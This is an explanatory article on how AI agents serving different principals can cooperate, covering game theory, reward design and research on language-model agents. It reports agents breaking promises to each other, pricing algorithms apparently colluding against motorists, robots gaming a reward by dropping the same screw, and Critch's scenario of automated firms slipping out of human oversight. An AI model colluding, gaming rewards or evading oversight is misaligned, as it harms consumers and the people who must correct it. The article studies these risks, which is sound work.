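# Cooperation among AI agents that do not share goals

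## What does it mean for AI agents with different goals to cooperate?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or editing code, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents that serve different principals increasingly interact in markets and shared codebases, and their goals often differ because their principals' goals do. Researchers who study cooperation among such agents examine how they can still reach results that are good for all of them. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

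Firms already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to the trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). Suppose that two rival makers of washing machines each have an agent that orders the same scarce chip from the same supplier, which divides its stock in proportion to the orders it receives. Each agent can order what its firm needs or pad the order. If both order honestly, the firms get equal shares. If only one pads, it takes chips that would have gone to its rival, whose production line stops. If both pad, the shares are the same as under honest orders, but each firm has also tied up cash in deposits on chips that never arrive. Both firms would prefer two honest orders to two padded ones, yet each firm's agent does better by padding.

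### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe such a case by giving each agent a utility, or payoff, for every outcome: a number that is higher the better the outcome suits that agent. To say that an agent "prefers" an outcome means only that the outcome has a higher number. In an agent that learns by trial and error, the reward it receives in training plays this part. A strategy is an agent's full plan of action, covering every situation that could come up. The chip case has a single decision, so a strategy there is just one of the two ways of ordering. Call honest ordering "cooperating" and padding "defecting", and the case fits this table, where agent A's payoff stands first in each cell:

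| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story about prison sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the story to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. In the story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can keep silent or inform on the other.

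If agent B cooperates, agent A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one point more whatever B does, so even a perfect forecast of B's move would not change A's choice. A strategy dominates another if it does better against everything the other side might do, so defecting dominates cooperating here. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because an agent still gains a point by breaking its promise.

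A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Of the four cells, only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one agent cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting as well.

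A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 2. From any of the other three outcomes, any change makes at least one agent worse off. Those three outcomes form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. Only mutual defection, the equilibrium, is not on it. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate.

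Welfare is a combined measure of how well a stated group fares, usually the sum of its members' utilities. Here it is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Adding payoffs across agents is meaningful only if a point for A is worth the same as a point for B. The argument for defecting didn't need this assumption, because it used only the order of each agent's own payoffs. If every 3 in the table became 300, that argument would still hold, but welfare would be highest when one firm starves the other of chips.

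### Common goals, mixed motives and pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts strategic situations by how closely the agents' payoffs move together. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', while in games of pure conflict, such as chess, whatever raises one agent's payoff lowers the other's. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, because the agents' interests only partly agree. The chip case is a mixed-motive game because the firms agree that two honest orders are better than two padded ones but disagree about who should get the extra chips if only one pads.

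Pure conflict leaves no room for cooperation, but it is rare. There are 144 distinct two-player games with two moves each, when games are classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up, if only against the third. Even a two-player game that looks like pure conflict can leave room for cooperation if one player can pay the other. Suppose one outcome gives A 10 and B nothing, while another gives A 9 and B 5. The two players rank these outcomes in opposite order. But if B can pay A 2 of its 5, the second outcome gives A 11 and B 3, and both prefer it.

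AI research has studied pure conflict more than its rarity would suggest. Dafoe and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics. They used keywords as a rough guide to each paper's subject.

The AI company Anthropic ran a small market among its staff in which language-model agents had mixed motives. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how agents built on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week, each with a $100 budget and with no human intervention once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, the seller's agent asked $75 for a worn folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Both sides could gain from a sale, but a higher price helped the seller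 at the buyer's expense.

Both of those agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, but they still haggled because they served different people. Agents can be alike without sharing a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that each want to win a prize only one can have. Their positions are symmetric, but they would have a common goal only if they ranked the outcomes identically, as teammates do when they win or lose together. Similarly, two purchasing agents are rivals even if both have the same instruction to "get the best terms for your firm".

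The conflict remains even when each agent serves its principal faithfully. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and its agent "vertical" and the relation between several principals "horizontal". Research on AI alignment addresses the vertical relation by trying to make a system's goals match what its principal intends. If that research succeeds completely, each washing-machine firm's agent will have exactly the firm's goals, so the two agents will conflict over chips as much as the firms do.

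### What counts as cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues describe problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They define cooperation more precisely in terms of Pareto improvements. Agents cooperate when they jointly take actions that benefit them all, in a situation where they could have ended up with a worse outcome. This definition is central to their research agenda, which lists four capabilities that cooperation requires, from understanding other agents to building institutions.

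To cooperate, agents with different goals need an outcome that both prefer to what they would otherwise get. They don't need shared values or goodwill, and neither has to care about the other's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, which each agent prefers to mutual defection because its own payoff is higher.

A change can raise "joint welfare" without being one that "benefits them all." When A defects against a cooperating B, the total is 3, higher than the 2 of mutual defection, but B gets 0 instead of 1. Moving from mutual defection to this outcome therefore raises joint welfare but is not a Pareto improvement. Under a looser standard from economics, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, the move counts as an improvement if A could compensate B for the loss. A could do this if points are transferable, since an even split of the 3 would give each agent 1.5. But the standard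 doesn't require A to actually compensate B, and B has no reason to go along if it expects no compensation. The stricter test of mutual benefit is therefore more useful for agents with separate principals.

Even the strict test doesn't cover how the agents divide the gain. In another run of Anthropic's market, the folding bicycle's seller was represented by an agent built on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same buyer got the bicycle for $38 instead of $65. If the seller preferred $38 to keeping the bicycle, both sales count as cooperation, even though the seller received $27 less in this one. Much of the difficulty of cooperation in practice comes from choosing among outcomes that are all better than no deal.

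### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues name three ways a group of agents can go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want.

Agents can fail even when they share a goal. For example, two drivers who care only about avoiding a crash do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but badly if they choose differently. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, and nothing in the drivers' goals favours either one. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium agents reach when there are several. Hammond and colleagues created a version of this problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. They trained one copy on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and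 the other on an Indian rule of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy followed its own rule correctly, so the failures were not due to the model's weakness, although it is long out of date.

Fear of what the other side will choose can have a similar effect. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag get 1 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both hunters prefer to hunt stag together. But if the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag yields p − 1.2(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds about 55%. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare will therefore hunt hare. Talking can help here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because a hunter who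 announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag.

Agents that can communicate do not always cooperate well. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add two compatible features to the same codebase and let them message each other. Pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, a rate around 50% lower than when one agent added both features. The agents left direct questions unanswered and broke explicit promises.

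In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an invoice calculation in eight steps. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The failure was in the rounding. The agent that computed tax had instructions to pass on its figure unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoice had instructions to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run and exchanged more messages than the teams of four, but never settled the question. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. That is plausible, and the invoice result comes from one model on one artificial task, but it suggests that somebody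 has to be responsible for how two agents' work fits together.

Conflict is less likely to fade as agents become more capable, because it comes from their incentives. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would leave some agent better off and none worse off. War and litigation qualify, and so does the outcome in which both firms pad their chip orders. The outcome in which one firm pads and the other runs short does not, since any change would leave the padding firm worse off. An outcome can therefore be grossly unfair without counting as conflict. Their examples include GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking a little more, but all lost if the resource collapsed. Of the 15 models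 tested, all now superseded, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Hammond and colleagues' example of collusion is German petrol stations, which began in 2017 to adopt software that adjusts prices in response to competitors' prices and other data. Researchers found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues take as strong evidence that the algorithms had come to collude. The payoff table for two chip buyers also fits two such stations, with a high price as "cooperate" and undercutting as "defect". Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is still a Pareto improvement for the stations, but the table leaves out the motorists who pay the higher prices.

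## Why is the problem usually put in terms of rewards, incentives and equilibria?

If the two washing-machine firms' agents keep padding their chip orders, a developer who builds both agents can change what each one tries to achieve, for instance by rewarding each for the firms' combined results. The chip supplier can't change the agents' goals, but it sets the rules for ordering. If it capped each firm at half the stock, padding would win no extra chips and would still tie up cash. An outside observer controls neither the goals nor the rules, and can only try to predict what behaviour the agents will settle into.

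Researchers have a framing for each of these positions. Reward alignment makes agents compatible by changing what each is trained or told to maximise. Rules are incentive compatible when each agent does best by acting truthfully or as the designer intends. Equilibrium convergence means that agents learning at the same time settle into an equilibrium.

### Where the framings come from

Reward alignment grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over time. The simplest way to extend this to several agents is to give them all the same reward. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's theory by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), AI researchers call this model a multi-agent Markov decision process and control theorists call it a Markov team. Algorithms designed for a single agent still work if the group acts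 as one decision maker. In a looser version, each agent keeps its own reward, possibly a private one, and the group maximises the average. For the chip buyers, the average is 2 if both order honestly, 1.5 if one pads and 1 if both pad. An agent that maximised the average would order honestly whatever the other did, but it would then be working partly for its firm's rival.

Incentive compatibility comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for self-interested participants. Participants send messages, such as bids or orders, and a rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Given assumptions about what participants want and believe, an economist can predict each rule's outcome and compare the rules. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. Later that decade, economists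 formulated the revelation principle, which greatly simplified the search for good rules. Roughly, the principle is that if a rule can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, so can a rule that asks participants for their private information and makes honesty their best policy.

Research on convergence began in game theory, where learning has a long history (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006, *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*). Each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also learning, so an order that worked last month may fail this month because a rival's agent has changed its behavior. Proofs for a single learner usually assume that the environment follows fixed rules, so they no longer apply. Theorists therefore had to ask whether the agents' behavior would ever stabilize, and the natural candidate for a stable outcome was a Nash equilibrium.

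Equilibrium also appears in the other two framings. Economists evaluate a rule by the equilibrium they predict it will produce. When a team shares one reward, the best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium, because no member can raise that reward by departing from it.

### Measurable targets and proofs

Each framing gives researchers a number to work on. For a team, the number is the total reward. For a set of rules, it is how much an agent could gain by lying, which should be zero. For learning agents, it is how much any of them could still gain by changing its strategy.

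These targets also allow proofs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, provably finds the right estimates for a single learner under certain conditions, including a finite number of situations and actions. Engineers value convergence proofs for several learners because they help predict how a system will behave. If a game has a unique equilibrium and the agents always reach it, the system behaves the same way each time and returns to that behaviour after a disturbance, according to *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023). The predicted behaviour can still be bad, as mutual padding shows.

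Researchers also use equilibrium as a target when training a single language model. Suppose that human judges prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. No scoring system can reproduce these judgements, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Researchers can instead treat training as a game between two versions of the model, in which a version wins when judges prefer its answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*. They explain that at an equilibrium of the basic version of the game, the model's answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival model in the permitted class. In the example, if all three preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium model gives each answer a third of the time.

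Researchers can also measure how far a model is from this equilibrium using the "duality gap", which is zero only at the equilibrium. If the gap is small, no rival can beat the model by much. But this guarantee depends on the judges' preferences staying fixed during training. It also applies to one model's answers, since the two players are part of the training method and do not act for different principals.

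### Shared assumptions

These results rest on assumptions that are explicit in the Markov game, the standard model of several learning agents. A researcher defines a Markov game by listing the agents, the possible situations and each agent's possible actions, then specifying how actions change the situation and what reward each agent gets. All of this stays fixed while the agents learn. The three framings likewise assume that each agent has a fixed utility and acts to maximise it, and that the players and their possible actions are known.

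Researchers often explicitly assume that agents maximise utility. *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction from 2003, states that learning agents are "most often selfish utility maximizers". Aiming for a Nash equilibrium requires even stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues call the equilibrium a reasonable target if all agents are rational and can reason without limit about what the others think, but they doubt that it suits practical agents, whose rationality and reasoning are limited.

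*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) proves that a game between limited agents may have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who can randomise have an equilibrium in which both choose each move a third of the time. If each player must commit to one move, there is no equilibrium, because whoever is not winning would gain by switching. The paper also proves that equilibria still exist in some classes of games and for some kinds of limitation, so the theory can still apply to some limited agents.

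Language-model agents fit these assumptions only loosely. Their aims come partly from training and partly from the text they are given, including their instructions. The same model can haggle for either side of a sale, as in Anthropic's staff market, so a researcher defining such an agent's utility must consider the model and its instructions together.

Even then, the utility may not stay fixed during a negotiation. In game theory, a message can change an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. A language model reads the other side's messages as part of the same text that contains its instructions, so a message could also change what it is trying to do. If the rival's agent writes that "responsible buyers put the supply chain first", the chip buyer might start to give weight to the supply chain, even though its principal never asked it to. Cai and colleagues list drift in a model's values,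 especially over long conversations and under adversarial testing, as an unsolved problem. Their warning is general, and they report no experiment that measures how large the drift is.

*ALIGN* (2026) partially tests whether language-model agents maximise a utility. The theory behind its scheme for delegating reasoning problems to several such agents assumes that an agent never submits an answer if another candidate answer would be strictly better for both the agent and its principal. This held for about 90% of problems, fairly consistently across agents and datasets. The assumption is therefore a good approximation for predicting average performance, but a proof that needs it to hold every time does not cover the other 10%. The agents and the principal were also working on the same problem, and their utilities tended to rise together, so agents that bargain for rivals would face a harder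 test. *ALIGN* also did not examine whether an agent's utility stays the same when its prompt changes.

The assumption that the players and their actions are known in advance is also doubtful. A purchasing agent has a known set of actions if it can only enter a quantity in a form, but not if it can write and run code, send emails and start other agents. Starting other agents can also add players after the game has begun. A simple payoff table may still describe a single order well, but it becomes less reliable the longer the agents interact and the more tools they have.

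### How common are these framings?

Surveys only partly support the claim that the problem is usually put in terms of rewards, incentives and equilibria. Zhang and colleagues call convergence to a Nash equilibrium the most common goal in the theory of multi-agent learning, and Cai and colleagues call two-player games the most common way to formalise alignment problems. However, neither survey counts how many papers use each of the three framings. Their scope also favours the work they find common, since Zhang and colleagues concentrate on algorithms with theoretical guarantees and Cai and colleagues cover research that uses game-theoretic concepts.

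Researchers have also disagreed about how much of the field these framings should cover. Shoham and colleagues sorted research on multi-agent learning into five agendas and argued that researchers should keep them separate. One alternative to seeking an equilibrium is to design the best learning strategy for one agent, given a particular class of agents it might meet. This is closer to the situation of a firm that controls only its own purchasing agent. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that their article described the overlap between game theory and AI well, but that multi-agent learning includes problems that game theory cannot usefully frame.

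### Two meanings of alignment

Agents can cooperate without having their rewards aligned, although the word "alignment" can suggest otherwise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An agent might do this because it shares the operator's values, or because cooperating gets it something else it wants. In a standard AI safety thought experiment, an AI cares only about making paperclips. Such an AI could do useful office work for a wage and spend the wage on paperclips. Its employer would find this behaviour acceptable, although the two would share no values.

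Sharing another's values is a more demanding standard than behaving acceptably. Some researchers fear that even a slight mismatch in values would lead to very different outcomes once a powerful system pursued its own version of them. Acceptable behaviour requires only that cooperation serve the agent better than its alternatives, which laws and contracts can help to ensure. The main objection is that this depends on a balance of power, since an AI far more capable than everyone else might not need to trade or fear the law. This objection is weaker for two firms' purchasing agents, because neither can simply take the other's chips.

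Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that researchers on multi-agent systems often use "alignment" to mean aligning agents' objectives with one another, whereas alignment researchers usually mean alignment with human intentions and values. They distinguish objective alignment, which lets agents complete a task together, from alignment with basic human values and from alignment with the preferences of particular users.

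One example is a relief effort after an earthquake. Agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company all want to deliver medical aid. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could align their objectives at the expense of human values by agreeing on an efficient plan that neglects the people in greatest need.

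Carichon and colleagues conclude that alignment is a "dynamic and social process" and that researchers cannot secure it once in training and assume it will last. Agents adapt to one another, and a group may conform to its most dominant member. The argument draws largely on studies of human groups, so it gives reasons to expect such effects among AI agents but does not show how often they occur. Under their proposed standard, "holistic alignment", agents should complete tasks together while respecting everyone's values and preferences and protecting human well-being. They accept that there may be no plan that satisfies all these demands and suggest choosing among Pareto-optimal compromises. This standard describes what people want more fully than a team reward does, but it lacks the single measurable target that made the team reward attractive.

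### Can the structure matter more than the agents?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch objected that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system. He doubted that progress on that case would be enough to prevent AI from causing human extinction. He also gave existing multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines.

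His 2021 follow-up, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that some processes continue regardless of which agents carry them out. When a group of friends walks to a restaurant, one may stop to look in a shop window, but the others keep going and that person catches up. Those at the front and back can swap places without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

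Critch applied this idea to competition between companies. In his story, companies that automate management outperform those that do not, so the rest automate too. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, people lose the ability to oversee them, and production eventually uses up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, engineering is automated before management, and in a third, banks adapt instead of falling behind. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives them. Making any one company's AI safer would therefore not be enough, and Critch recommended reducing the pressure and building more cooperative ways to interact. He described this as a problem of mechanism design, so his criticism applies more to the focus on individual agents' goals than to that on rules. He also saw work on agents and work on structure as complementary.

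Christiano replied in the comments that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. If each automated manager wanted what its shareholders wanted, it could still automate, trade and expand as fast as its competitors. It would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, which would include making sure they had food and oxygen. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce a company's efficiency very little. He agreed that better cooperation would help with many problems, but he expected cooperation among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to resemble cooperation among people. He therefore saw more value in improving human institutions than in research on multi-agent learning.

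Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined companies whose boards at first meet regularly to check an automated chief executive's decisions. The meetings slow each company down, so its board tells the system to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano responded that a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment.

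Much of the disagreement depends on how much a firm must give up to keep a system aligned in a competitive market. If a system stays faithful without supervision, boards lose little by insisting on alignment. If it needs frequent checks, boards face something like the chip buyers' dilemma, in which each gains speed by skipping the checks but all would prefer that nobody did. Christiano's reply is strong against the extinction story, because that story requires systems that act against their own principals' most basic interests. The reply does not remove the conflict between faithful agents of rival firms, such as the chip buyers. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Another commenter suggested that aligned systems could be asked to design more cooperative successors, which would make separate research on cooperation less urgent.

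### Four capabilities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues divide the problem by four capabilities that agents need to cooperate, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. Understanding means knowing other agents' beliefs, goals and abilities, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication means exchanging information despite differences in language or a lack of trust, such as when one car warns those behind it about debris.

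Commitment means making a promise that others have reason to believe. A driver may let another car into the lane only if that car is sure to cross it rather than stay in it. Institutions are the social structures that support cooperation, from informal norms to legal systems. On the road, they could include congestion charges or a navigation app that assigns routes to make everyone's journey faster, as long as drivers still have a reason to follow it.

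This division includes the older framings. Mechanism design falls mostly under institutions, and predicting another agent's behaviour falls under understanding. The division also treats communication and commitment as separate topics. The capability that agents lack differs from case to case. The stag hunters may only need to communicate, while the chip buyers need a way to make their promises binding, or a supplier that changes the rules.

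## Can the problem be solved by changing what each agent is rewarded for?

If one developer trained the purchasing agents for both washing-machine firms, it could reward each agent for the firms' combined result, for its own contribution to that result, or for its own firm's payoff with some weight on the other's. Any of these rewards would make honest ordering the better choice in the chip game. But rival firms rarely share a developer.

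### Team rewards and difference rewards

A team reward, which gives every agent the group's total or average, is enough to make both chip buyers order honestly. In larger groups, agents have trouble learning from it. An agent that does its job well may get less reward because another agent did badly, while an idle agent is rewarded for others' work. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, say that simply maximising the group's reward is ineffective because of this "lazy agent problem". They add that the group's total may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it adapt too closely to their particular teammates.

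A difference reward addresses the learning problem. It is the team's result with the agent minus the team's result without it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from 1999, calls one version the "Wonderful Life" reward and computes the result without the agent by holding the agent's action at a fixed value. If the fixed action in the chip game is honest ordering, agent A's reward is the firms' actual total minus the total if A had ordered honestly. Honest ordering always earns A 0. Padding earns it 3 − 4 = −1 if B is honest and 2 − 3 = −1 if B pads. B's choice doesn't affect A's reward, so A can see what its own choice did.

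The subtraction does not change which action is best for the group. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which any quantity that the agent's own action does not affect can be subtracted from the group's result. Any change in the agent's action that raises its reward must then raise the group's result by the same amount.

A difference reward makes a shared goal easier to learn, but that goal is still the group's total payoff. To calculate the reward, someone also has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which requires knowing how every member's payoff depends on that agent's actions. A warehouse owner may know this about its own robots, but two competing manufacturers would probably keep it from each other.

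### Concern for the other agent

A prosocial reward is the agent's own payoff plus the other agent's payoff multiplied by a weight, w. If B orders honestly, A gets 2 + 2w by doing the same and 3 by padding, since B then gets nothing. If B pads, A gets 3w by ordering honestly and 1 + w by padding. In both cases, honest ordering is better once w exceeds one half, so A can give the rival firm's payoff less weight than its own firm's. The threshold is one half because honest ordering lowers A's own payoff by one point and raises B's by two.

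If only A has such a weight, say 0.6, B still pads, because an agent that counts only its own payoff does better by padding whatever A does. A still orders honestly, because it values that outcome at 1.8 and the outcome of padding at 1.6. A's firm gets 0 and B's firm gets 3, whereas two selfish agents would have earned their firms 1 each.

Each firm must therefore decide whether to give its agent this concern, and the firms' payoffs are the same as in the original table. Each firm gets 2 if both do it and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. As long as neither agent can detect the other's weight and respond to it, the dilemma has only moved from the agents' orders to the firms' training decisions.

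One caring agent can achieve more in a Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish hunter would hunt stag only if it thought the chance of its partner doing so was above about 55%. For a hunter that values its partner's payoff as much as its own, the threshold is about 27%, because it also counts the harm to a partner left hunting stag alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that in two-player Stag Hunts, rewarding either agent partly for its partner's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. If one agent gives enough weight to its partner's payoff, joint hunting can become the only outcome on which learning settles. That agent hunts, its partner observes this and learns to hunt as well, and both get their highest payoff. A firm could therefore reward its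 own agent this way for purely selfish reasons.

The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer simulated five agents playing Stag Hunts with their neighbours in a network. When four agents were connected only to a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting together. One prosocial agent had little influence when every agent was connected to every other. In another game, agents each chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determined the project's success. Groups of five coordinated poorly in this game even when every agent was prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is better against a partner that adapts too little to learn to hunt.

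### Experiments in simulated commons

In 2017 and 2018, researchers tested these rewards on small neural networks that learned by trial and error in grid worlds. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, two agents on a five-by-five grid could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. Making one agent prosocial helped, because the other could easily learn to wait once its partner did. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moved towards the nearest agent. During early, random play, that agent usually ran into the stag alone and learned to stay away.

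Hughes and colleagues used groups of five and a different kind of concern, inequity aversion, which they took from behavioural economics. An inequity-averse agent loses utility when others earn more than it does, which they compare to envy, and when it earns more than others, which they compare to guilt. With two agents, the utility is:

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

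In the chip game, padding against an honest rival gives 3 − 3β. This is less than the 2 from mutual honesty when the guilt weight β is above one third, so mutual honesty becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual padding remains an equilibrium too, because ordering honestly against a padder gives −3α, which is never better than the 1 from mutual padding. The agents now face something like a Stag Hunt, whereas a prosocial weight above one half makes honest ordering the only sensible choice.

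Agents in a grid world earn points at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards gradually faded. Every agent could see every other agent's total. The experiments used two games:

- In Cleanup, each apple is worth 1 point, but waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples from growing. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean it.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50.

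Agents without inequity aversion failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. In Cleanup, groups did much better when all five agents had guilt, and two of the five consistently cleaned up waste. Envy did not help there, since fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that picked too much. The fines consumed a large part of what the group gained.

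Part of the benefit came from timing. Overpicking brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, so agents have difficulty learning that one causes the other. Guilt and envy produced a penalty at the moment of overpicking, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed that penalty, the benefit disappeared. These rewards therefore helped agents learn the consequences of their actions as well as changing what they wanted. Like the prosocial agents in the chip game, the guilty agents were still what Hughes and colleagues call "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have guilt.

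Hughes and colleagues also chose their weights by trial and error, and got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead fits the guilt weight to data from human participants. Its two agents take turns over 20 rounds choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and each choice affects both agents. The design compares the fitted weight, 1.118, with an arbitrary 0.5, a weight of 1 and no guilt. Human data may give a better starting point than a search, but a weight that suits people in a lottery might not suit agents that compete for supplies.

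*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed the reward of only one language-model agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual cooperation became that agent's best outcome. It reports that this agent could guide the pair to a result that was good for both. However, the agent was also learning how its moves affected the other agent's learning, so the success cannot be credited to the new reward alone.

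*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents that show concern for others although no designer specified it. It models each agent as maximising the sum of its own payoff, a weighted share of its estimate of the others' payoffs, and a term for the stability of the system. The weight changes over repeated rounds. Among identical agents it tends to drift towards 1, so that they maximise total welfare, but very unequal agents do not reach that result. A firm whose agent behaves this way may give up some of its own payoff without having decided to, and it cannot count on a rival's agent to do the same.

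### Goals stated in language

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-written numerical rewards for groups of agents are becoming obsolete. They describe warehouse robots that earn points for picking up screws while assembling furniture, and learn to pick up and drop the same screw repeatedly. They propose that a person instead state the goal in words, such as working together efficiently without collisions. A language model could turn this description into reward code and revise the code after observing the robots. Alternatively, agents built on language models could follow the goal directly and coordinate by talking.

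The main evidence comes from EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. According to Su and colleagues, its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so writing reward code is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes mainly from single agents and that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. Their paper proposes five multi-agent experiments, including one with social dilemmas, but reports no results from them.

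Other papers have begun to apply the idea to groups. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) warns that rewards written by a language model can accidentally encourage teammates to compete, which it calls "incentive drift", and adds a formal check on each reward program. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a language model write the agents' behaviour directly as code. In one condition, the model receives only the average reward from its previous attempt, and in another it also receives measures such as equality and the absence of aggression. All the agents run the same code, so the model determines how all of them behave.

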